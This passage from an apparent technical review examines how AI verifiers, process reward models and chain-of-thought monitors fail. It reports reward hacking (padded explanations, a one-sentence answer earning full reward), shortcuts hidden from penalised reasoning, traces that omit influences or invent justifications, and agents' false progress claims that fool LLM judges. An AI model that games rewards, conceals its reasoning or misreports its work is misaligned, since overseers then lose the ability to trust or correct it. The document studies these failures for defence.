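**Edited traces.** The researchers first tested how edits to a trace changed its score. Rewording, lengthening or shortening a correct solution should not matter, and it changed the score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. The scores responded much less reliably to errors. Inserting an unfounded assumption, for example that two numbers were both greater than 20, lowered the Qwen score by 0.78 on average but the Skywork score by only 0.15. Removing the question altogether lowered the scores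 by only 0.07 and 0.20 respectively, so the scorers cannot be checking that the steps answer it.

**Optimised text.** Next, they used an optimiser to find strings of text that raise a flawed solution's score. With the smallest Skywork model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, a 100-token string found using eight flawed solutions raised the average score of eight others from 0.31 to 0.92. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's score rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and the Qwen model's score fell.

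**Training for the score.** Finally, the researchers trained a small language model on AIME problems with the process reward model's score as its only reward. They summarise the outcome as rewards above 0.9 with under 4% of answers correct, but the detailed results differ between the two scorers. With Skywork, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4%. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within a hundred training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no inferences, so a scorer that checks only for invalid ones would not penalise it.

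The model in training had only 1.5 billion parameters, and AIME problems were probably too hard for it whatever the reward, so its low accuracy is unsurprising. The evidence against the scorers is that the reward rose so much while accuracy stayed low. To test how much of the rise in the Skywork reward came from style, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 in training, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from style.

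Rewording made almost no difference in the first test, probably because ordinary solutions rarely contain the phrasing that the scorer overvalues, whereas training led the model to use it. The Qwen scorer also held up against the optimiser but then failed completely in training. Passing either of the milder tests was therefore no evidence that a scorer would hold up in training.

### Which errors a model learns to exploit

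For most tasks, nobody can measure a verifier's error exactly, because there is no perfect verifier to compare it with. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task small enough to enumerate, which is to explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks an agent's request. A request has ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role, with 124,416 possible combinations. A program can check every combination and find all the minimal sufficient reasons for a decision. Each is a smallest set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are.

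The exact score rewards an explanation for citing the features that matter and no others. Let P be the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and R the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers, taking whichever minimal reason it covers best. Apart from penalties for excessive length or the wrong decision, the score is:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An explanation that cites eight features when only three matter has P = 3/8 and R = 1, and scores about 0.55.

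Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven kinds of flawed verifier and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each, while the exact checker scored every output in the background. The model's true score started at 0.731. Where the table gives two figures for one setting, they come from two runs.

| Verifier that supplied the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact checker | 0.838 and 0.905 |
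| Accepts any set of features that is enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Rewards citing the right features and ignores extra ones | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature with 30% probability | 0.641 |
| Lacks one of the access rules | 0.875 and 0.840 |
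| Cannot tell certain related features apart | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Uses a language model to read the citations | 0.865 |

The model exploited the two verifiers that did not penalise extra features. It learned to pad its explanations by citing nearly every feature, because doing so was certain to include the ones that mattered. The first of these verifiers gave a score of 0.940 on test cases where the true score had fallen to 0.667. The explanations were no longer than usual, so a length check would not have revealed the padding.

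The other errors were less dangerous. Random misreading wasted part of the training signal, and at higher rates it did about as much damage as padding, but it had no pattern the model could learn to exploit. The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every output full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The verifier with a missing rule did no measurable harm. It scored many explanations wrongly but still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, and this kind of training depends mainly on the ranking.

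That last result applies only to training. Deleting a single rule changed the correct decision in up to 10% of all combinations. A verifier that is out of date by one rule may be good enough for teaching a model to explain itself and still approve payments that the company has forbidden.

Arunkumar and colleagues could partly predict the damage before training. They measured a verifier's selection error s, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, and the share u of training steps that carry any signal. In their first set of runs the loss in true score was roughly:

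damage ≈ β · s · u

with β = 1.81 for verifiers that score too generously and 0.77 for those that score too harshly. When they repeated the work with different software and models, the values fell to 0.57 and 0.18. Generous verifiers again did more damage for the same selection error, but the size of the damage did not carry over, and the researchers could not explain why. They trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters. Their practical advice is to prefer a harsh verifier to a generous one where a choice is necessary.

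Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion from the wider literature. If a and f are a verifier's rates of false acceptance and false alarm, and its errors are random, theory predicts that they scale the training signal by:

J = 1 − a − f

VeryTrace's two rates would give a J of 0.79, which is ample. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% on clean rewards. In another, the verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word, and accuracy fell from 86% to under 1%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often a verifier errs matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce the error. An error rate measured on ordinary traces, such as VeryTrace's 9.7%, is therefore a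 poor guide to how the verifier would handle a crafted trace.

### Training the scorer against an opponent

One response is to look for the scorer's weak spots before anyone else does. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train two models together. A generator tries to rewrite a correct step as a wrong one, and the scorer judges whether the result is correct. The scorer gets +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The generator gets +1 if the scorer accepts its wrong step, 0 if the scorer rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. A program determines which steps are wrong by comparing them with a reference solution. The generator's errors become subtler during training. On a problem about dice, it first miscounted the odd faces and later averaged two probabilities that it should have weighted.

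The researchers used the scorer to guide other models through mathematics problems. They report accuracy 3.4 percentage points higher than with the best competing scorer, and 5.3 points higher on problems unlike the training data. The advantage may be smaller, since a plain average of their results on individual benchmarks gives about 2.3 points. The scorer also worked as a training reward. In one run, a model trained on its scores reached 86.8% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 80.0% when the reward depended only on the final answer.

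It still missed one kind of error repeatedly, theorems applied where their conditions do not hold. In one example, a model had to decide whether this series converges:

Σ (−1)^⌊√n⌋ / √n

The model applied a theorem about series whose signs alternate from term to term, and the scorer accepted the step. In this series, the same sign repeats in ever longer runs, so the theorem doesn't apply. Each run adds up to about 2, so the series doesn't converge. Juneja and colleagues call the convergence "conditional" in their comment on the example, which is also wrong and shows how hard it can be for people to label such steps correctly. As with the omitted clause in the payment policy, the rule is genuine and the inference looks right, but a condition for using the rule is not met.

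Juneja and colleagues judged the scorer by the accuracy of the models it guided and by its agreement with human labels. Their main experiments did not include a new opponent searching for weaknesses in the finished scorer, a test the small Skywork model failed badly. They prove that their game has an equilibrium but do not claim that training reaches it. Even at the equilibrium, the scorer would be guaranteed to counter only this generator, not every possible arguer.

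### Treating the trace as untrusted input

Guo and colleagues assume that the model that wrote the trace may be compromised. Earlier work had shown that someone who tampers with a model's training can make it write fluent reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. TraceGuard therefore screens a trace much as a firewall screens network traffic. A small model on the company's own hardware reads the task, the trace and the answer before any other software uses them. It marks a step as supported if it follows from the task and the earlier steps, and as unsupported otherwise. Anything that depends on an unsupported step also counts as unsupported.

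That last requirement is hard to teach. After a first round of training on 4,000 labelled traces, the model still relied too much on familiar phrasing. In one trace, the subtraction M = 813 − 125 had been changed to an addition. The model accepted the altered step and the next one, whose arithmetic was correct but started from the wrong value. A second round rewarded the model for finding the exact steps that were unsupported and for giving a verdict consistent with them.

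The test set had 4,100 traces, and a verdict counted as correct only if the label on every step was also right. On this measure, TraceGuard's 4-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 93.5% over three families of attack, while an untrained model with 20 billion parameters scored between 32% and 42%. The large commercial model GPT-5.6-Terra scored over 99% from instructions alone, so the reasons to use TraceGuard are cost, speed and keeping confidential traces inside the company.

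Guo and colleagues also tested TraceGuard against an opponent that adapts. Another language model rewrote each faulty trace up to 20 times, keeping the fault and learning after each attempt only whether TraceGuard had passed the trace. TraceGuard caught every rewritten version in 73.3% of the runs, compared with 20.0% for the same model without the special training. This is a large improvement, but the opponent still got a faulty trace through in more than a quarter of the runs, and an operator who wants a particular trace accepted could easily make 20 attempts.

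The test problems were all arithmetic, symbolic puzzles or common-sense questions. None involved an agent with tools, and the skill may not transfer to one. When the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter version on common-sense questions alone, its strict score on symbolic puzzles was about 48 points lower than with the full training. They did not use TraceGuard's verdicts to train the model that writes the traces, so nobody knows whether such a model would learn to exploit TraceGuard. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tried any defence against exploitable false acceptances during training, each on a single task or a few models.

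TraceGuard could catch the agent that left out the clause about recent changes, provided the task included the full policy. But it compares each step with the task and the earlier steps, so if the task contains the false supplier record with the thief's telephone number, every step of the argument has support. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that TraceGuard cannot verify computation that the model left out of the trace or misrepresented in it.

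## Faithfulness: whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A trace can pass every check on its steps and still leave out the reason for the action, as in the third version of the invoice payment. The supplier did confirm the new account, but the model would have paid without that confirmation because a note on the invoice demanded same-day payment.

A trace is unfaithful if it omits something that influenced the model or cites a reason that made no difference. The invoice trace has both faults, since it omits the note and cites a phone call whose outcome didn't matter. Careful reading wouldn't reveal either fault, because each concerns what the model would have done in other circumstances. Researchers therefore change the circumstances and run the model again. They plant a hint in the prompt to find omitted influences, or edit the trace to find reasons that made no difference.

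### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025, testing its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 on multiple-choice questions. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Another told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system and gave it the answer. When a hint had worked, Claude mentioned it in its trace 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The unfaithful traces were on average substantially longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

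The researchers then trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting a model that relied more on its written reasoning to disclose more. The disclosure rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings fewer than 2% of the traces mentioned the hint. Many traces instead contained an invented argument for the wrong answer.

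Both models are long out of date, but the limitation Anthropic acknowledged still matters. The questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning, and a model can copy an answer from a hint without working anything out. The study therefore shows that models often omit an influence they can use without writing about it, but leaves open what happens when they need to write out their reasoning to reach an answer.

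In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models that produce a reasoning text ("thinking tokens") and then a separate answer for the user. Young paired 498 questions with six kinds of misleading hint. Of roughly 35,000 responses, 10,506 gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young searched both the reasoning and the answer in each of those 10,506 for words related to the hint.

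| Where the response mentioned the hint | Share of the 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning text and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in two cases out of three, compared with about one in eight for someone who also read the reasoning. The share of cases that mentioned the hint only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, and none of 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B mentioned a hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, 58.8% of responses mentioned it in both the reasoning and the answer, but when it was leaked or stolen information, 62.7% mentioned it only in the reasoning.

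These figures are rough. Young counted a mention whenever a text contained one of a few keywords, such as "professor", "pattern" or "source". This misses paraphrases and counts unrelated uses of words like "pattern". Young also counted every wrong answer that matched the hint as influenced by it, without requiring that the model answer differently when it had no hint, so some of the 11.8% may be ordinary mistakes. In a companion study, Young found that the choice of classifier alone can shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points. So the gap between Anthropic's 25% and the roughly 88% of reasoning texts that mentioned the hint here is poor evidence that models have become more faithful.

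The reasoning usually mentioned the hint, while the answer usually left it out. Young applied the same keywords to both, so the choice of keywords is less likely to explain the difference. Young did not test providers' summaries, which might keep the mention or drop it.

### Editing the trace

In the other test, researchers alter a finished trace by cutting it short, inserting an error or rewording it, then let the model answer from the altered version. If the answer stays the same after they remove or corrupt a step, the model probably didn't need that step.

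Young cites 2023 experiments by Lanham and colleagues in which models often reached the right answer even after the researchers disrupted the stated reasoning. In such cases the text may justify an answer that the model would have given anyway. Young also cites a 2026 study that found a "Reasoning Horizon" 70 to 85% of the way through a trace, after which the text has less and less influence on the answer. This is a problem for auditors because the tidy statement of reasons tends to come at the end.

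The answer may also stay the same because the model notices the inserted error and works around it, or because another sentence in the trace supports the same conclusion. The model might never have written the edited trace itself, so its reaction may not be typical.

### Testing the payment

Suppose the company reruns its agent in a simulated environment and deletes the note from the invoice, changes what the supplier says on the phone, or does both. If the third version's story is right, the results should look like this.

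| | Supplier confirms | Supplier denies |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice with the note | Pays | Pays |
| Invoice without the note | Pays | Does not pay |

The simple hint test, which removes only the note, would miss the problem. The agent would still pay because the supplier's confirmation is enough by itself, so the note would appear to have no influence. Changing only the supplier's answer reveals more, because the agent pays even after a denial when the note is present. Only the bottom right cell shows that the note is responsible and that the agent otherwise follows the policy. Philosophers call this kind of case overdetermination, meaning that two causes are present and either would have been enough.

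The company would need several runs for each cell, because a model can act differently on the same input. It would also have to suspect the note already, and an agent that has read a long email thread may have hundreds of sentences in its context that could have swayed it. A customer who can't see a closed model's raw reasoning can't edit it, but can still vary the invoice and the tool results. Even a clear result shows only how the model tends to behave with such invoices, so it is strong but indirect evidence about the payment the agent already made.

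### The argument from necessity

Nobody can run these experiments on every payment, so confidence in traces rests partly on a general argument about why models write their reasoning down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from AI companies and research institutes, sets out that argument.

1. A model can do only a limited amount of reasoning without writing anything down.
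2. Some harmful actions take more reasoning than that.
3. To carry out such an action, the model must write down intermediate steps and build on them.
4. It writes those steps in language that a reader can understand.
5. So a reader can see at least part of the reasoning behind the action.

The first three lines reflect how language models work. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text, much as a person needs paper for long division. Using a hint takes no such chain, so it need not appear in the text. This explains why the hint studies gave such poor results and why those results don't generalize to all traces.

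Actions that need little reasoning fall outside the argument. For those, a reader depends on the model's propensity to disclose, meaning its habit of writing down what influenced it even when it doesn't have to. Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, measured how much sturdier necessity is than habit. They gave models a hidden second task alongside the main one, and another model read the traces for signs of it. Their score multiplies the share of completed hidden tasks that the monitor caught by the share of clean runs that it correctly passed:

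score = TPR × TNR

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. An open-weight model scored 0.94. After the researchers trained it to write its reasoning in the voices of various characters, the score fell to 0.68, although the training examples had nothing to do with monitors and nobody had asked the model to hide anything. Explicitly asking for concealment lowered the score further.

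Retraining lowered the model's score less on physics problems that required written reasoning. The retrained model's score was 0.07 below the original's on those problems, and 0.16 below on problems it could solve without writing. Hidden tasks were also easier to catch when they took an agent many steps. A prompt asking the model to state openly what had influenced it recovered much of the loss and, in one test, raised the score above the original. Developers should be careful with any training that shapes the style of the reasoning, even for harmless purposes.

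### How much models can do without writing

The necessity argument applies to fewer tasks as models get better at reasoning without text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that this ability improves as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. Lowering it is one of the main aims of that training, so a developer can weaken this protection by building a better model. Some architecture changes also weaken it. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

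draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the same link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, and asks all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. The post also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes text through the same layers repeatedly. Such a model can do more computation for each token, which weakens the first line of the argument directly.

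The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked these changes in its tests of unreleased models. Its *Technical primer* defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening. The full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

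According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for the earlier models that AISI had tested was estimated at about 6 minutes. Yong and colleagues cite a finding that the length of task models can manage without written reasoning has roughly doubled each year. At that rate, a rise from 6 to 40 minutes, or about 2.7 doublings, would take well over two years, if the two measures are comparable.

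Skill at contest mathematics may not carry over to planning a fraud, which involves other people and facts that the model has to look up. But given the trend, the argument from necessity is unlikely to hold for a single payment, because deciding to obey a note on an invoice is far easier than a 40-minute problem and was within reach of much weaker models. The argument applies better to schemes that take planning, such as spreading payments over several weeks to stay below an approval limit, though it will apply to fewer of them as models improve.

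Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer even as they get harder to monitor. If so, a company could expect fewer bad payments but would find it harder to confirm that from the traces.

### How far models control what they write

The fourth line of the argument assumes that the necessary steps appear in readable form. A model with good control over its reasoning text could solve the problem and leave out the revealing steps.

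OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, measured how well 13 models could control their reasoning when instructed to. The researchers paired each of over 13,000 benchmark problems with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of their traces. Many noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. The conference abstract, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, gives the example of solving a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions of that kind 5% of the time.

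Larger models had somewhat more control, and models that reasoned for longer had less. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its compliance slightly. An automated search found prompts that improved compliance, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction. OpenAI concluded that this ability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but warned that the instructions were only a proxy for the real concern, whether a model could keep its own aims out of its trace.

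That reassurance weakened within months. In March, OpenAI reported that one open-weight model's control over its reasoning fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. By November, OpenAI was reporting that reinforcement learning can increase control, as can training on text written by other models. Both findings can be true, since the March result came from one model trained on mathematics, but that result is no longer a good reason to expect that more training generally makes models less able to shape their reasoning.

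According to 凤凰网科技, AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still had difficulty doing so over texts of tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models given explicit instructions and had no figures on how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, observes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any model current in autumn 2026, so control has not risen steadily with newer models. Nobody knew how much control it had when Google released it, because OpenAI's benchmark did not yet exist. A developer therefore can't infer a model's level of control from its release date or general ability, and has to measure it.

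A model's weak control over its reasoning trace is reassuring when the trace is long. But an invoice trace may be only four sentences, and leaving out one short note is much easier than avoiding a word throughout pages of reasoning about genetics.

### Penalising what a trace reveals

Penalising traces that reveal bad conduct is risky, because a model can avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning the conduct instead of giving it up.

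Suppose a model earns a reward r for doing a task honestly and r + h for taking a shortcut that the grader wrongly accepts. The developer subtracts a penalty p whenever the trace mentions the shortcut.

| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Honest work | r |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the trace | r + h − p |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | r + h |

A large penalty p makes the mentioned shortcut earn less than honest work, but the unmentioned shortcut still earns the most, however large p is. Training will therefore favour the unmentioned shortcut if the model can take it without writing about it. The penalty works as intended only when the shortcut requires written reasoning, and fewer shortcuts require it as models improve.

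Google measured this effect by analysing an existing small run in which training had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted by Cheng). The run contributed to no released model. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with such shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

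A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the conduct was getting worse. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the traces didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number they mentioned openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On that assumption, much of the 61% drop came from traces that still disclosed the shortcut but in fewer or milder words.

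In a similar run that Google used for comparison, the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

Grading a model's reasoning during training does not always do measurable harm. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally done this to some models, and concluded after an investigation that the effects were unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, judged in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised. The effect probably depends on how much pressure the training put on the reasoning and whether the model had anything to gain by leaving things out of it.

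### Training traces to be informative

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found that a model's reasoning can become less revealing even when training puts no pressure on it. They propose countering this by rewarding traces that carry information about what the model goes on to do.

Let X be the prompt, Z the trace, O the output or action, and Y the property that a monitor looks for, such as whether a payment breaks company policy. The mutual information I(A; B | C) measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A for someone who already knows C. It is zero if B adds nothing. Let δ be the gain in accuracy that an ideal monitor gets from reading the trace as well as the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that:

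0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

For example, if the trace carries 0.02 units of information about Y (in natural logarithms), it can improve the monitor's accuracy by at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points. A trace with no information about Y gives no improvement.

They also split what a trace reveals about an action into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The first part concerns the property the monitor cares about, and the second covers everything else about the action. A payment trace might determine the date and reference line of a transfer but give no information about whether the transfer breaks policy. The left side would then be positive and I(Y; Z | X) would be zero. This qualifies the argument from necessity. If a model needs its trace to do a task, the trace must carry information about the output, but not necessarily the information a monitor wants.

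**The objective.** Since nobody can list in advance every property worth monitoring, Anwar and colleagues train the model to increase the whole of I(O; Z | X), which requires neither labels nor a monitor. The model makes K = 16 attempts at each prompt x, each with its own trace z and output o. For attempt i, the estimate is:

Î_i = log π(o_i | z_i, x) − log [ (1/K) · Σ_k π(o_i | z_k, x) ]

Here π(o | z, x) is the probability that the model gives output o after that prompt and that trace. Suppose a payment has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace but only 0.45 on average across all 16 traces. The estimate is then log 2, or about 0.69. If the payment has a probability of 0.9 after every trace, the estimate is zero. That is the situation in the third version of the invoice payment, where the note in the prompt has settled the matter before the model writes a word. The full reward adds this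 term, scaled by a and capped at b, to the ordinary reward for the task:

R = R_task + min(a · Î_i, b)

The researchers also divide Î by the length of the output, so that the model gains nothing by producing longer ones.

One setting used simple programming problems. The model saw two unit tests and earned its reward by passing them, even if it only wrote their expected answers into the code. A third, hidden test showed whether the program really worked. Another setting used hard mathematics problems with a faulty grader that accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.

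In the mathematics setting, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also earned a reward for satisfying a monitor that read its traces. It learned to write working that looked genuine and then submit an answer that exploited the grader. Adding the mutual-information term reduced this exploitation and made the traces more transparent. Across three environments, the term made the traces cover more of what determined the output and kept them highly readable. It could keep traces as monitorable as a method that used the correct labels, which developers would not normally have.

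*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports further tests on three models whose reasoning had already become less revealing. One had learned to compress its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without this problem, the training objective made unsafe responses easier to predict for monitors that read the trace and for probes that read the model's internal activity.

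These results counter the claim that monitorability can only decline, though so far only in models with planted exploits or deliberately damaged reasoning. The theory also doesn't guarantee that raising I(O; Z | X) preserves what the trace reveals about Y. Training could remove some information while adding more, as Anwar and colleagues acknowledge. A model could in principle earn the reward by announcing its output in advance, although they did not see this happen. A trace consisting only of "I will pay this invoice" would predict the payment very well but omit the note.

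### Unfaithful traces and useless ones

A trace can therefore be informative or faithful without being both. In the fifth version of the payment, with the dishonest clerk, the trace gave the model's real reasons but contained no clue to the fraud. Young cites Meek and colleagues, who separate the two properties in the same way, and METR, which argues that reasoning text can be informative even when it misstates how the model reached its answer. If an agent writes that it will split a payment to avoid the approval limit, the company should stop the payment, whether or not that sentence caused the agent's decision.

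A trace with nothing suspicious in it is harder to interpret, and its value depends on how often the model mentions its shortcuts. Suppose one run in ten involves a forbidden shortcut, honest runs never mention one, and the verifier notices every mention. If the model mentions a share m of its shortcuts, the chance that a run with a clean trace involved a shortcut is:

P = 0.1(1 − m) / [0.1(1 − m) + 0.9]

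The table applies this formula to disclosure rates from the studies above. The rates come from very different tasks, so the results illustrate the arithmetic and do not predict how any agent would behave.

| Source of the rate | Share mentioned | Chance of a shortcut after a clean trace |
|---|---|---|
| Google, start of the run | 88.8% | 1.2% |
| Google, end of the run | 63.6% | 3.9% |
| Anthropic, hints given to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 7.7% |
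| Anthropic, rewarded shortcuts, upper figure | 2% | 9.8% |

At the end of Google's run, the traces left more than a third of the shortcuts unmentioned, so they were often unfaithful. They were still useful, because they revealed the rest and a clean trace cut the estimated chance of a shortcut by more than half. At a disclosure rate of 2%, a clean trace is almost worthless, because it barely lowers that chance from the 10% the company would have assumed without reading anything. The text might look equally convincing in both cases, so the company needs a recent measurement of m for its own model on similar work. Further training can make that measurement obsolete.

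## How the wording of a trace changes a language model's verdict

A trace that did not influence the agent's action can still influence whoever reads it. The reader is often a language model, which usually receives the task, the trace and the action record as one text. *Gaming the Judge* (2026), a study of language models as verifiers, prints a typical prompt. The model receives the user's task, a single list of the agent's thoughts and actions, and screenshots of the pages the agent visited, and has to judge whether the agent succeeded.

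In a prompt of this kind, a language model can accept a claim in the trace in place of the evidence that should support it. An auditor treats a bank receipt differently from a note saying that the bank sent one, but the model receives both as text. Even if headings distinguish them, nothing forces the model to give them different weight.

In the fourth version of the invoice payment, the phone call described in the trace is missing from the action record. A program that matches every reported call with a logged one would reject the trace. A language model is given the same information, but it has to notice the missing entry even though a fluent sentence in the trace supplies what the entry would have contained. If it treats that sentence as a record of the call, it will conclude that the agent followed the policy.

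This explanation is an inference from how verdicts change in the experiments below, which did not examine what happens inside the models.

### The same actions with different reasoning

The researchers behind *Gaming the Judge* changed the reasoning in agents' runs and nothing else. They describe a run of K steps as:

T = (o_1, c_1, a_1), …, (o_K, c_K, a_K)

Here o is what the agent observed, usually a screenshot, c is its reasoning at that step, and a is its action. Another language model rewrote every c and left every o and a unchanged, producing an altered run T̃. A failed run still counts as failed after this change, so a verifier that relied on the actions and observations would keep its verdict.

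The main measure is the judgment flip rate. It is the probability that a verifier J accepts a failed run after the rewriting, given that it correctly rejected the run before:

JFR = Pr[ J(T̃) = success | J(T) = failure ]

The data were 800 runs by web agents on 659 tasks, such as booking, shopping and looking up information. The verifiers were nine models that can read images, including GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

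The published rates imply that 360 of the 800 runs had failed. With the original reasoning, GPT-4o wrongly accepted 105 of these, or 29%. When the new reasoning claimed progress that the agent had not made, the flip rate was 41.8%, so GPT-4o now accepted about 107 of the 255 failures it had caught before. It also rejected a few failures it had previously accepted, and its false-acceptance rate rose overall by 27 percentage points, to about 56%. The paper's headline figure of up to 90% is a relative increase.

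Rewriting the reasoning to sound more confident, without adding claims, typically raised the false-acceptance rate by 5 to 10 points. Making it sound slower and more careful had less effect. False claims of progress raised the rate most on average, with increases of 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Invented faults in the website also misled some verifiers, and raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate by 7.8 points.

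In one run, an agent had to find a hot spring package in Beppu, Japan, starting on 30 March, but it clicked 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the run and gave the date error as its reason. The agent's reasoning was then rewritten to say that it had selected 30 March and that the system had confirmed it. Gemini accepted this version, although the click on 31 March was still in the record.

To check whether the verifiers were misreading the screenshots, the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions and tested GPT-4o again. False claims of progress still raised its false-acceptance rate by 17.5 points, so misreading screenshots explains some of the effect, but probably not most of it.

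In the main experiment, a separate model wrote the misleading text after the run, so a real agent might never produce such text. An earlier test in the same study partly addresses this concern. Two agents built on the same model attempted 50 web tasks. One was told to report problems plainly, and the other was told to sound confident and play problems down. They succeeded about equally often, but GPT-4o overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 22.9 percentage points, and GLM-4.1V overestimated it by 19.6.

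GPT-5 labeled 500 of the 800 runs as successes or failures. The researchers justify this by its perfect agreement with a human annotator on 50 tasks, but that is weak evidence, because the scores they report for two other models on those tasks are only possible if the sample had two or four positive cases. Wrong labels would matter less for the flips, because the rewriting left the actions unchanged and a verdict based on them should not have changed either. The nine verifiers date from 2024 and 2025, and the size of the effect may be quite different for current models.

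### Why ordinary accuracy was a poor guide

The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points false acceptance rose when the reasoning falsely claimed progress. A company choosing a verifier would normally compare candidates on ordinary runs, and so would miss this rise. The warning was an instruction to the verifier to base its verdict on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly.

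| Verifier | F1 on original runs | False acceptance on original runs | Rise | Rise with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.87 | 6% | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.85 | 16% | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 29% | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.81 | 42% | 36 | 32 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o have almost the same F1, but the rise for GPT-4o was more than three times as large. F1 doesn't reflect this difference because it combines two kinds of error, so a lenient verifier and a strict one can have similar scores. GPT-4o accepted 92% of the successful runs and many of the failures, whereas o4-mini accepted only 80% of the successes and very few failures.

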